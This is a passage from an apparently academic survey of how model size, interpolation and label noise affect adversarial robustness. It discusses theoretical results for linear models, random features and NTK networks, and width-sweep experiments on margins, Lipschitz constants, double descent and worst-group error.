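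The flipped-label example from the proofs for classifiers shows how loose the bound is. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, the count there requires $p$ to be at least about $\tfrac{\eta}{2}S^2nd$. Substituting this into the middle term gives $\sqrt{\eta/2}$ for any $S$. For $\eta = 0.1$, the bound on the gap is 0.22 at the smallest $p$ the count allows, while the best interpolating classifier has a gap of 0.10. With 100 times as many parameters, the bound is above 2.

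The bound must also hold for the worst classifier in the class. Two of the earlier examples had zero training error and $S$ near 0.9, yet one had the lowest possible test error and the other did no better than guessing. Their test errors therefore can't be predicted from $S$ and training error alone. Von Berg and colleagues write that overparameterisation "may not harm generalization", but they prove only that it is necessary for a stable fit. They also leave open whether their bound is vacuous for overparameterised networks, as bounds of this type often are.

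More and colleagues approach robust test error without counting parameters at all. Their class contains every function with values between $-1$ and $+1$ and Lipschitz constant at most $L$. If such a function has squared training error $\hat R_0$ on clean inputs, its gap under perturbations of radius $r$ is at least

$$\sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{\hat R_0} + Lr\right)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.36$, $\hat R_0 = 0.25$, $L = 0.5$ and $r = 0.1$, this is about 0.06, so even a partial fit to the noise forces a robust gap. Their upper bound on the complexity of the class contains a term of order $n^{-1/d}$. At $d = 100$, reducing this term to 0.1 would take $10^{100}$ examples, so the combined result is informative only in low dimension. The result doesn't distinguish a network from a lookup table with the same $L$, so it can't show whether extra parameters help or hurt. More and colleagues note that $p$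 would enter only through further assumptions, such as isoperimetry.

Whether interpolation is harmless therefore depends on which interpolating function training finds.

### Linear regression: accurate on clean inputs, fragile under attack

In linear regression with more weights than examples, many weight vectors fit the data, and gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Bartlett and colleagues' condition for benign overfitting applies to this solution.

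If we sort the directions in input space by how much the data vary along them, from most to least, we can call the first $k$ strong and the rest weak. The effective number of weak directions, $R_k$, is the square of their total variance divided by the sum of the squares of their individual variances. If they all have the same variance, $R_k$ is just their number. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) uses a form of the condition in which overfitting is benign if four quantities go to zero as $n$ grows: $k/n$, $n/R_k$, the part of the true pattern that lies in the weak directions, and the amount by which the weak directions shrink the estimate of the rest of the pattern.

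For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 10 strong directions with variance 1, and 100,000 weak directions with variance 0.0001, and the true pattern uses only the strong directions. The weak part of each input has squared length $T = 10$, and the weak parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular. The model can therefore fit the noise in one label by adding a small multiple of that input's weak part to the weights, with little effect on its predictions for other inputs. On new inputs, noise raises the squared error by about $\sigma^2(k/n + n/R_k) = 0.02\,\sigma^2$, so the overfitting is benign.

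An adversary can raise the squared error from fitting noise from $0.02\,\sigma^2$ to about $20\,\sigma^2$ by perturbing the input by a tenth of its length. The multiples that absorb the noise add up to a weight vector with squared norm of about $n\sigma^2/T = 100\,\sigma^2$. A new input has almost no overlap with this vector by chance, but an adversary can move the input in its direction. Inputs have length of about 4.5, so the perturbation changes the prediction by about $0.45 \times 10\,\sigma = 4.5\,\sigma$.

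Hao and Zhang proved that, under the conditions for benign overfitting, the minimum-norm solution's excess clean error can go to zero while its error under attack grows without limit, for any fixed perturbation radius. This happens if the label noise $\sigma^2$ stays well above $T/n$. The true function has bounded weights, so it is robust. Without label noise, the error under attack doesn't grow this way, because the solution is a projection of the true weights and its norm can't exceed theirs.

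The example also separates the effect of size from the effect of fitting noise. Splitting each weak direction into two, each with half the variance, leaves $T$ unchanged. This halves the clean test error caused by noise in those directions, but the norm, and so the damage under attack, stays the same. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared norm of the weights, keeps all 100,010 parameters but stops fitting the noise. With a penalty coefficient of 90, the squared norm due to noise falls from $100\,\sigma^2$ to about $\sigma^2$, so most of the fragility came from interpolation. The training error rises to about $0.8\,\sigma^2$, and the estimate of the true pattern shrinks by 9%.

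Hao and Zhang also proved that, under additional conditions, no ridge penalty makes both clean and adversarial error small. The conditions are, roughly, that the variances and the true weights decline slowly from one direction to the next. A penalty strong enough to remove the noise then also removes much of the true pattern.

Donhauser and co-authors found in 2021 that interpolation can hurt robust error even without noise. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) summarises that work as showing that overparameterisation hurts the robust error of adversarially trained linear models. This is compatible with Hao and Zhang's point about clean labels because the two use different standards. A projection of the true weights has a small norm but can still point in the wrong direction. If inputs vary equally in all $d$ directions, the cosine of the angle between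 the projection and the true weights is about $\sqrt{n/d}$, which is only 0.5 when $d = 4n$. An adversary can exploit the misaligned part, which grows when dimensions are added without more data.

None of these results covers models near $p = nd$, because a linear model has one weight per input dimension and therefore always has $p = d$. As Bombari and colleagues point out, the law of robustness already rules out a robust interpolating fit for such models. Hao and Zhang present their theorem as disproving the idea that benign overfitting in large models also brings robustness. Their claim is fair for the linear models they study, but it doesn't conflict with the law, which only gives a necessary condition.

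### Linear classification: a case where robust overfitting is benign

The result changes for classification, because a classifier only has to get the sign of its score right. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, studied two clusters of inputs centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with independent noise of roughly unit size in every coordinate and a small share $\eta$ of wrong labels. They proved that adversarial training can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, while both clean and robust test error come close to $\eta$.

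The first step of gradient descent from zero already shows how this works. It gives weights proportional to

$$w = \sum_i y_i x_i.$$

With 50 examples, 5 of them mislabelled, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\|\mu\| = 10$, each input has length of about 100. A mislabelled training point's overlap with itself adds about 10,000 to the score for its given label, while the cluster pattern shared by the other 49 points contributes about 4,000 against it. The classifier therefore fits the wrong label, and the point lies about 7 from the decision boundary. A new input has no such self-overlap, so the cluster pattern determines its predicted label. Its distance from the boundary averages about 4.9, with a standard deviation of 1. The clean test error is 10.0%, which is the noise level, and the robust test error under perturbations of length 2 is about 10.2%.

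The weak directions of this problem have a total variance of about $T = 10{,}000$, far more than $n$. In regression, this much variance would shrink the predictions to about a third of their correct size, which would greatly increase the squared error. Shrinking a score doesn't change its sign, so a classifier can benefit from the small weights that a large $T$ allows without the shrinkage causing errors. This explains much of the difference from Hao and Zhang's result, whose conditions for benign overfitting rule out such a large $T$.

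The theorem requires $d$ to be at least of order $n^2\log n$ and at least of order $n\|\mu\|^2$, and $\|\mu\|$ to grow faster than $d^{1/4}$. In experiments with 50 training examples and 10% wrong labels, Chen and colleagues let $\|\mu\|$ grow as a power of $d$. With exponents of 0.3 and 0.4, clean and robust error fell steadily towards 10% as $d$ increased. With an exponent of 0.2, both errors fell at first and then rose. Extra parameters help in this model only if the extra input dimensions carry enough signal.

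The perturbations are also small relative to the input, because the theorem caps their Euclidean length at a constant while the length of an input grows as $\sqrt d$. If the adversary is instead limited by the largest change to any single value, the tolerable change shrinks as $d$ grows, even in absolute terms. The benign result is compatible with the law for classifiers, which allows average margins of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)} = 1/\sqrt n$ times the input length. In the example this is 14%, and the classifier achieves about 5%.

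### Random features and the neural tangent kernel

To study what happens as $p$ passes $nd$, we need a model whose size doesn't depend on the input dimension. Bombari and colleagues analysed two such models, both of the form $f(x) = \Phi(x)\cdot\theta$, where $\Phi$ is a fixed list of features. Training adjusts only $\theta$, so the minimum-norm solution still has a formula.

In the random features model, the features are the outputs of $k$ neurons whose incoming weights stay at their random starting values:

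$$\Phi(x) = \phi(Vx),$$

where $V$ is a random $k \times d$ matrix and $\phi$ is the activation. This is a two-layer network in which only the second layer learns, so $p = k$.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) model approximates a two-layer network in which the first layer learns. It replaces the network's output with its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights around their random initial values. The approximation is good for very wide networks in which each weight barely changes during training. Each neuron contributes $d$ features, one for each of its incoming weights, so a network with $2k$ neurons has $p = 2kd$ features.

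Bombari and colleagues measured the sensitivity of the trained function at a new input,

$$\|x\|\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|.$$

A sensitivity of 10 means a perturbation of 1% of the input's length can change the output by about 0.1. Here, a model is called robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as $n$ and $d$ grow. Sensitivity describes a typical new input, unlike the Lipschitz constant, which describes the worst one.

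For random features, Bombari and colleagues proved that sensitivity is at least of order $n^{1/6}$, however large $k$ is. The theorem assumes noisy labels, $k$ well above $n$ and $d$, $n$ well below $d^{3/2}$, and an activation with a nonzero average slope. When $n$ is at least $d$, the steps of the proof give a lower bound of order $d/\sqrt n$, which is 10 for $n = 10{,}000$ and $d = 1{,}000$, ignoring constants. With a billion parameters, the law of robustness would allow a sensitivity of about 0.1, so meeting the law's size requirement does not make this model robust. However, they cite earlier work in which random features models show double descent and reach their lowest clean test error when heavily overparameterised.

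For the NTK model with an even activation (one with $\phi(-t) = \phi(t)$), they proved an upper bound. When $k$ is at least of order $n$, sensitivity is at most of order

$$\log k\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

This matches the law's lower bound apart from the logarithm. In this model, somewhat more than $nd$ parameters are therefore both necessary and sufficient for a robust fit, and ordinary gradient descent finds it.

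The difference comes from how the neurons' contributions add up. The gradient at a new input is a product of the labels, the inverse of a matrix of similarities between training inputs, and an "interaction matrix" that measures how changes in the new input's features line up with the training features. The inverse shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ as the network widens. In the interaction matrix, each neuron's contribution depends on the slope of its activation. If the average slope isn't zero, the contributions share a common direction and their sum grows in proportion to $k$. This growth cancels the shrinking of the inverse, so widening the network doesn't change the sensitivity. With an even activation, positive and negative slopes balance, so the contributions partly cancel and their sum grows only like $\sqrt k$. The sensitivity therefore falls like $1/\sqrt k$.

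On this account, the symmetry of the activation may matter more than the choice between random features and the NTK, and the experiments support that. Bombari and colleagues trained both models on Gaussian inputs with $d = 1{,}000$ and $n$ between 400 and 1,600. With $\phi(t) = t^2$, sensitivity kept falling as either model grew. With $\phi = \tanh$, it levelled off in both, and the NTK model's plateau was about ten times the level reached with $t^2$. The activation also made a visible difference on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

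The proof of the positive result requires $k$ to be at most of order $d$, and a robust fit requires $k$ to be larger than $n$, so the result covers only datasets with fewer examples than input dimensions, which excludes CIFAR-10. The even activation also seriously restricts what the model can learn. Replacing $x$ with $-x$ flips the signs of both $x$ and $\phi'(Wx)$. The NTK features are products of the two, so they don't change, and the model gives $x$ and $-x$ the same output. If the true label is the sign of one coordinate and the inputs are symmetric about zero, a model of any size can't do better than guessing. The theorem therefore establishes low sensitivity but not low robust error.

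### When training stops in low dimension

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, kept the input dimension fixed and let the network become infinitely wide. This removed $p$ as a variable, so they could compare early stopping with training until the network interpolates.

They first worked out the lowest adversarial error that any method can guarantee when the true function has smoothness $s$ (roughly, $s$ derivatives of bounded size). For perturbations of radius $r$, it is of order

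$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)} + r^{2\min(1,s)}.$$

The first term is the usual error from learning from $n$ examples. The second arises because the true function can change over a distance $r$. For $s > d/2$, a wide network reaches this rate if training stops at time $n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$, which is about 190 when $d = 3$, $s = 2$ and $n = 10{,}000$. An infinitely wide network with ordinary training can therefore be as robust as any method allows, up to a constant.

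This no longer holds if training continues until the network fits the noise. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the adversarial error of the interpolating network is at least of order $\log(nr^d)$. Here $nr^d$ is roughly the number of training points within reach of the adversary, who can move a new input onto whichever of them has the noisiest label. Among $N$ such points, the largest label error is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, so the squared error is about $2\sigma^2\log N$, or $14\,\sigma^2$ for $N = 1{,}000$. This reasoning assumes only that the model passes through the training points, so it applies to any interpolating model, whatever its size.

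It also explains why interpolating noisy labels can destroy a classifier's robustness. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Sanyal and co-authors (2021) found that ordinarily trained interpolating classifiers are unlikely to be robust when labels are noisy, and that under certain conditions a robust classifier can't overfit noisy labels at all. Suppose 10,000 training points lie evenly in a unit square and 10% have wrong labels. A typical new input then has about eight mislabelled points within a distance of 0.05. An interpolating classifier reproduces those wrong labels, so an adversary who can move the input that far can nearly always succeed. With the same number of points in a ten-dimensional cube, the expected number of mislabelled points within that distance is less than a billionth, and the argument no longer applies. This is why the examples in which classifiers fit noise with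 large margins are all high-dimensional.

In low dimension, an interpolating model can have low clean error and still have high adversarial error. Following earlier work, Hou and colleagues added a narrow spike to the NTK so that the fitted function follows the true one closely except very near each training point. The model's clean error goes to zero as $n$ grows, but its adversarial error diverges.

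The theorem for finite training times applies only after time $n^{6/d+1}$, which is $10^{12}$ in the example above, but harm appeared sooner in the experiments. On two synthetic datasets and a set of diabetes records with ten variables, adversarial error first fell with training time and then rose. It grew drastically on the one-dimensional dataset and levelled off at a high value on the other two. Clean error also fell and then rose, so the overfitting in these experiments wasn't benign even without an adversary. Hou and colleagues also point out that Hao and Zhang's extension to the NTK relies on assumptions that nearly reduce it to a linear model, so evidence about interpolating NTK networks in high dimension is still limited.

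### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

In high dimension, the usual robust error can be large even for a classifier that labels every input correctly. In the earlier example of Gaussian inputs labelled by the sign of one coordinate, a perturbation of length $1/\sqrt d$ can move 68% of inputs across the true boundary. The usual robust error compares predictions on the perturbed inputs with the original labels, so the true rule has a robust error of 68%.

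Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, therefore considered "consistent" attacks, which must leave the true score unchanged. For a linear classifier with weights $\hat w$, such an attack can use only $\hat w_\perp$, the part of $\hat w$ perpendicular to the true weights. With Euclidean perturbations of length up to $r$, an attack that changes the label exists exactly when

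$$r\,\|\hat w_\perp\| \ge |\hat w \cdot x|.$$

The true rule has $\hat w_\perp = 0$, so it is not vulnerable. In this setting, a classifier learned from limited data is never perfectly aligned with the true rule, so it always remains somewhat vulnerable.

Vilucchio and colleagues used a latent-variable model to vary the number of parameters. A hidden vector of $d$ numbers determines the label, and the classifier sees $p$ noisy features of that vector, so $p$ can change while the underlying problem stays the same. Earlier results show that such models behave like random features models. The adversary perturbs the hidden vector, and adversarial training uses the best choice of penalty and training radius. They derived exact formulas for the errors when $n$, $d$ and $p$ grow in proportion.

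Over the plotted range, the usual robust error stayed roughly constant or rose slightly as $p/n$ increased. The share of inputs misclassified under consistent attacks fell, counting those the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. The share it gets right until a consistent attack changes its prediction rose slightly. Clean error is the first share minus the second, so it must have fallen by more than the second share rose. A large model in this setting therefore makes fewer mistakes overall, although an adversary can change slightly more of its correct answers. Vilucchio and colleagues saw the same trends in a trained two-layer ReLU network on the same kind of data.

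They also derive a reversal of both consistent-attack trends as $p/n$ goes to infinity, but this result is doubtful. In their formulas, the correlation between the learned score and the true one goes to zero in that limit, which would push clean error to 50%. But their model fixes the total variance of the noise across all features. As $p$ grows, the noise vectors of different examples become nearly perpendicular and act like a ridge penalty, and the classifier can still learn from the hidden coordinates. With a reasonable amount of data, clean error should then settle well below 50%.

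Hassani and Javanmard studied adversarial training in random features regression and call their finding "the curse of overparametrization". Together with the work of Donhauser and co-authors, this finding means that extra parameters don't reliably lower robust error under adversarial training, even in models simple enough to solve.

The table shows how size affects each kind of error in these models. In linear models $p = d$, so adding parameters also changes the inputs.

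| Model | Training | Effect of larger $p$ on clean error | Effect of larger $p$ on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with many weak directions (Bartlett and colleagues; Hao and Zhang) | Minimum-norm fit to noisy labels | Falls towards the best possible if the weak directions multiply and their total variance stays fixed | No improvement if total weak variance stays fixed; error under attack diverges as $n$ grows |
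| Linear regression, equal variance in all directions, no noise | Minimum-norm fit | Rises once $d > n$ | Alignment with the true weights worsens |
| Linear classification, two clusters (Chen and colleagues) | Adversarial training that fits all labels | Falls to the noise level if the signal grows fast enough with $d$ | Same, for small perturbations |
| Random features, activation with nonzero average slope (Bombari and colleagues) | Minimum-norm fit to noisy labels | Double descent, lowest at large $p$ | Sensitivity stays high at every size |
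| NTK, even activation (Bombari and colleagues) | Minimum-norm fit | Not analysed | Sensitivity falls as $\sqrt{nd/p}$, proved for $n$ below about $d$ |
| NTK, infinite width, fixed $d$ (Hou and colleagues) | Early stopping | $p$ is infinite; best possible rate | Best possible rate |
| NTK, infinite width, fixed $d$ (Hou and colleagues) | Fit to noisy labels | $p$ is infinite; depends on the kernel | Error under attack diverges as $n$ grows |
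| Latent-variable classification (Vilucchio and colleagues) | Adversarial training, tuned | Falls over the plotted range | Usual robust error flat or slightly higher; total error under label-preserving attacks lower |

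## Experiments with ordinary training: wider networks, margins and test accuracy

The solvable models leave open what happens in real networks with several trained layers. Experimenters study this by training one architecture at several widths (the number of neurons or image filters in each layer) on the same data. The experiments below use ordinary training, in which no adversary perturbs the inputs.

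### Margins in networks of increasing width

To test their law for classifiers, von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks (MLPs) with four or eight hidden layers and widths of 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048. They used MNIST, which has 60,000 training digits of 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. They also trained convolutional networks of widths 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR-10 and, on MNIST, MLPs with step activations, whose scores jump instead of changing smoothly. They trained each network until it classified at least 99% of its training images correctly, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They left out the eight-layer MLP of width 128 on CIFAR-10 because it hadn't reached 99% after 400 passes through the data.

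To estimate class stability $S$, they ran several attacks on each test image at seven radii between 0.01 and 2.0, recorded the shortest perturbation that changed the label, or 2.0 if every attack failed, and averaged over images. To estimate the normalised co-stability, they divided the average gap between the highest and second-highest scores by an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, computed with a method called ECLipsE.

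Class stability rose with width in every sweep except one, and tended to level off. On CIFAR-10, both stability measures followed the same trend as test accuracy, while the usual weight norms did not. The convolutional networks and the step-activation networks showed the same pattern for $S$.

The exception was the eight-layer MLP on MNIST, where stability first fell as width increased. Von Berg and colleagues attribute this to training time. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99%, while the widest needed two, and training with cross-entropy keeps enlarging margins after the predicted labels are correct. With seven passes at every width, stability rose with width throughout.

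But that fix may overcorrect. A wide network that fits the data after two passes gets five more to enlarge its margins, while a narrow one that needs all seven gets none. A second check, with widths up to 16,384, is more convincing because the widest networks all needed about the same number of passes, and stability still rose with width among them. On CIFAR-10 the bias probably works against the reported trend, since narrow networks are harder to fit there and so train for longer.

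### What the margin measurements can support

A successful attack finds a point across the decision boundary, but a nearer one may exist, so the recorded distance is at least as large as the true margin. Von Berg and colleagues call their values conservative lower bounds because they record 2.0 when every attack fails. That description is correct only for images whose true margin is above 2.0. For all other images, the estimate is exact or too high.

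Failed attacks were most common on the largest networks, so part of the rise in $S$ could come from attacks working less well on wide networks. But the attacks succeeded on more than 90% of images, and wrongly recording 2.0 for a tenth of the images could add at most 0.2 to the average. The step-activation results are harder to trust because a step function has zero slope almost everywhere, so an attack that follows the slope needs a smooth substitute. A poor substitute would make margins look larger.

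Class stability $S$ doesn't use the true labels, so it averages the margins of correct and wrong predictions together. The CIFAR-10 MLPs classified only about 50% of test images correctly, which means about half of the margins in the average belong to wrong predictions. Enlarging those margins makes the mistakes harder to reverse. The experiments show that wider networks put more distance between test images and their decision boundaries, but not that they classify more images robustly.

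Because the experimenters set the width, we can reasonably conclude that width raised measured stability under this training recipe, apart from the effect of training time. The link between stability and test accuracy is only a correlation across four or five widths. Wider networks might have become more accurate for some other reason that also enlarged their margins.

### How close the networks come to nd parameters

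The widest CIFAR-10 MLP has $3{,}072 \times 2{,}048 \approx 6.3$ million weights in its first layer and $7 \times 2{,}048^2 \approx 29.4$ million between its hidden layers, about 36 million in total. That is more than 700 weights per training image, but still less than $nd$, which is about 154 million. The table gives the same calculation for other eight-layer MLPs.

| Data and width | $p$ | $p/n$ | $p/(nd)$ |
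|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 | 1.2 million | 25 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, 2,048 | 36 million | 710 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 128 | 0.22 million | 3.6 | 0.005 |
| MNIST, 2,048 | 31 million | 520 | 0.66 |
| MNIST, 16,384 | 1.9 billion | 32,000 | 40 |

All of these networks are overparameterised, so the sweeps don't compare $p \approx n$ with $p \approx nd$. Only the extended MNIST sweep passes $nd$, somewhere between widths 2,048 and 4,096, and von Berg and colleagues report no change in behaviour there. If the threshold depends on the effective dimension instead, it is much lower. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10 effective dimensions for MNIST, which would put the threshold at around 600,000 parameters. The sweep passes that between widths 128 and 256.

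The law is also of little use for these networks. It limits the stability of classifiers whose training error is at least $\varepsilon$ below $R^*$, the lowest test error in their class. MLPs commonly misclassify under 2% of MNIST's test digits, so $\varepsilon$ can be at most about 0.02. With $K = c = 1$ and inputs of length about 1, the limit on $S$ at $p = n$ would then be about 5.4, several times the length of an input. For CIFAR-10, nobody knows $R^*$, because training may have missed much better networks of the same size. The law allows stability to rise with width but doesn't predict it, because a necessary condition on size doesn't imply that training will use the extra parameters to enlarge margins.

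### Gaussian data with increasing variance

Von Berg and colleagues also ran a small test of the isoperimetry assumption. They drew 784-dimensional Gaussian inputs with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, set a linear classification task, and trained four-layer MLPs of the same five widths. They trained every network for as long as the narrowest needed to reach 99% training accuracy. The isoperimetric constant $c$ of these inputs is proportional to $\sigma^2 d$. When $c$ was of order 1, stability rose with width and then levelled off. At larger variances the plateau disappeared, and stability eventually fell as the networks grew.

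If the task is to report the sign of a fixed linear function, the average margin plateaus because it has an upper limit. As shown earlier, the largest average margin that a classifier with evenly split labels can have on such data is about $0.8\sigma$, which the true flat boundary already achieves. A wide network can approach this limit but can't exceed it.

The fall at large variance is harder to interpret. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that weaker concentration disrupts the benefit of size, though they say confirming this would need more widths and more complex datasets. But a Gaussian satisfies isoperimetry at every variance, and if the labels depend only on the sign of a linear function, changing the variance only changes the units. For example, multiplying all inputs by 10 multiplies all margins by 10 and $c$ by 100, so the law's limit on $S$, which is proportional to $\sqrt c$, also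 grows by a factor of 10.

The cause of the fall must therefore depend on absolute scale. Training can depend on scale, but these MLPs use batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each neuron and should remove most of the effect. The attack radii could also explain the fall if they stopped at 2.0 here too, because typical margins exceed 2.0 once $\sigma$ is above about 2.5. Testing isoperimetry properly would require changing the shape of the distribution, for example by confining the inputs to fewer dimensions or giving them heavier tails.

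### Double descent in deep networks

The sweeps of von Berg and colleagues include only networks that fit their training data, but earlier experiments also covered smaller ones. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained standard image networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes), with up to 20% of the training labels replaced by random wrong ones. They also trained transformers on translation. Test error followed the double descent curve that Belkin and colleagues had described for simpler models, peaking at the interpolation threshold.

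Label noise made the peak stronger. With correct labels, residual networks (deep networks with shortcut connections between layers) showed only a plateau on CIFAR-10 but still showed a peak on CIFAR-100. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the peak to how few networks fit the data at the threshold, much as Belkin and colleagues did.

They found that the position of the peak depends on the whole training procedure. They define a procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error:

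$$\mathrm{EMC} = \max\{n : \mathbb{E}[\text{training error on } n \text{ examples}] \le \varepsilon\}.$$

"Deep Double Descent" defines the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with an average training error of at most $\varepsilon$, and uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$ as a rule of thumb. The peak in test error appears where the EMC is close to the actual number of training examples. Longer training raises the EMC, so the test error of a single large network can fall, rise and fall again during training. Data augmentation and extra examples move the peak towards larger networks, and for some transformers, 4.5 times as much data gave worse test performance.

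Later work has made the peak look less important in practice. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same experiments, states that the peak occurs without early stopping or regularisation, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that nobody should expect to see it under usual practice. The same paper points out that the parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity in nonlinear models. Two other studies found measures that rise up to the threshold and then fall. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), the measure is the effective number of parameters that a trained network uses on CIFAR-10 test images, though the number it uses on training images keeps rising. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), it is the effective dimensionality of a residual network on CIFAR-100.

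Extra parameters therefore raise clean test error in a limited range around the threshold, far below $nd$. The small convolutional network in these experiments has layers of $k$, $2k$, $4k$ and $8k$ filters. With the usual 3 by 3 filters, it has about 76,000 parameters at $k = 14$, or 1.5 per CIFAR-10 training image, and 1.6 million at $k = 64$, or 1% of $nd$. The largest residual network, the standard ResNet18, has about 11 million parameters, or 7% of $nd$.

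### Measured Lipschitz constants

If larger networks fit the noise more smoothly, their Lipschitz constants should fall as the networks grow past the threshold. Nobody can compute the exact constant of a large network, so researchers use substitutes. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, measured the network's steepest slope at each training point and took the root mean square across the points. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, took the largest of these slopes, a lower bound on the true constant. Both teams also computed the standard upper bound, which is each layer's largest stretching factor, multiplied together.

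These measures and test error all rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell. Gamba and colleagues saw this in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers. With 20% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the threshold was at width 14 for convolutional networks and width 5 for residual networks. Slopes measured at test images, and even at random noise far from any image, followed the same pattern.

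The upper bound can be almost meaningless for deep networks. For ResNet50, a 50-layer network, on the large image collection ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found that it was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound. The lower bound seems much closer to the true value. In a two-dimensional example where they could sample the whole input space densely, the lower bound was 135.8, the steepest slope they found was 144.2, and the upper bound was 389.1. On ImageNet, they took the 1,000 training images where the slope was steepest and mixed them to look for steeper places, but the slopes less than doubled.

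These results are still indirect evidence about margins, because a network's scores can shrink or grow without moving its decision boundary. Cross-entropy training keeps pushing scores up, and a network near the threshold needs long training to fit the data, so part of its high slope may reflect large scores. Khromov and Singh partly address this problem, because they found similar curves with squared error, which prevents such rescaling.

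They also varied the share of randomly relabelled CIFAR-10 images from 0 to 100%. At every noise level, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant first rose and then fell as width increased. At a fixed width, more noise made the function steeper only while the network could still memorise the labels. Past that point the function flattened, because a constant is the best response to labels that the network can neither predict nor memorise. Very wide networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did. Fitting random labels is the setting closest to the law of Bubeck and Sellke, and the direction of this result agrees with the law. But the law's lower bound falls as $1/\sqrt p$, and a decline alone doesn't confirm that rate.

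Gamba and colleagues suggest why training finds smoother functions in larger networks. In the first layer, the input and the weights affect the output only through their product, so a function that reacts strongly to small changes in its input must also react strongly to small changes in its weights. They prove that

$$\frac{\min_i \|x_i\|^2}{\|\theta_1\|^2}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x f\|^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2,$$

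where $\theta_1$ is the first layer's weight matrix and the averages are over the training set. Large networks fitted the data in fewer passes, their weights moved relatively less from their starting values, and they ended where the loss was flatter. Networks near the threshold kept getting steeper for as long as training continued. The inequality is only an upper limit on input sensitivity, so it makes this account plausible without proving that faster fitting causes the smoothness.

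### Where larger networks did worse: rare groups

The clearest case of larger models doing harm under non-adversarial training involves a different kind of robustness. Suppose most waterbirds in a training set appear against water and most landbirds against land. A classifier can do well on average by using the background, but it will then fail on waterbirds photographed on land. Each combination of label and background is a group, and worst-group error is the error rate in the group where the classifier does worst.

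Margins don't measure whether a classifier relies on misleading cues such as the background. A classifier that uses the background to identify birds can have large margins, because moving a bird from water to land changes the image far more than a small perturbation does. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, simulated this with 100 "core" features that depend on the label and 100 much less noisy "spurious" features that usually agree with it. A flat boundary that uses only the spurious features is at a distance of about 10 from nearly every input, yet it misclassifies almost every example in the minority groups, where those features disagree with the label. A boundary that uses only the core features performs equally well on all groups, but about 5% of inputs lie within a distance of 1 from it.

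Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of widths 1 to 96 to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men. They gave rare groups more weight in the loss, so that each group counted equally. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. On the Waterbirds dataset, they used a random features model. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with only 90 features, while models that fitted all the training data had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

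They explain the result by how many examples a model has to memorise. Their simulation has 3,000 examples, 10% of them in the minority groups. A rule based on the spurious features gets nearly all the other examples right, so a model using it must memorise about 300 to fit everything. The core features are noisier, and the best rule based on them gets about 16% wrong, which leaves about 480 to memorise. Training tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, which here is the one that uses the spurious features and memorises less. A small model can't memorise the minority examples, so the extra importance they are given in training pushes it towards the core features.

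By the same count, extra size should stop hurting when the groups are equally large, because the spurious rule then leaves 1,500 examples to memorise and the core rule leaves fewer. In the simulations with balanced groups, the overparameterised models did have a lower worst-group error than all of the smaller ones. Sagawa and colleagues also proved that, for linear models with many added noise features, the largest-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds when the minority makes up less than about one in 2,000 examples and the spurious feature is precise enough. Reweighting doesn't help, because once a linear model can separate all the training points, unregularised training converges to that same classifier whatever weights the examples have.

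Discarding data worked better than reweighting it. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the images. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. On the balanced data, increasing the size of the model lowered both errors. The harm therefore came from large models completely fitting unbalanced data.

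Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, separate size from interpolation more sharply. In their model, an input with label $y$ is

$$x = y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta\,\mu_s + \text{Gaussian noise},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the core signal, $\mu_s$ is the spurious one, and $\theta$ differs between environments, such as two hospitals. Training data come from two environments, and the robust error is the error at the worst $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$. If a linear classifier depends on $\mu_s$ at least as much as on $\mu_c$, some negative $\theta$ makes the two contributions cancel, and the classifier is then no better than guessing.

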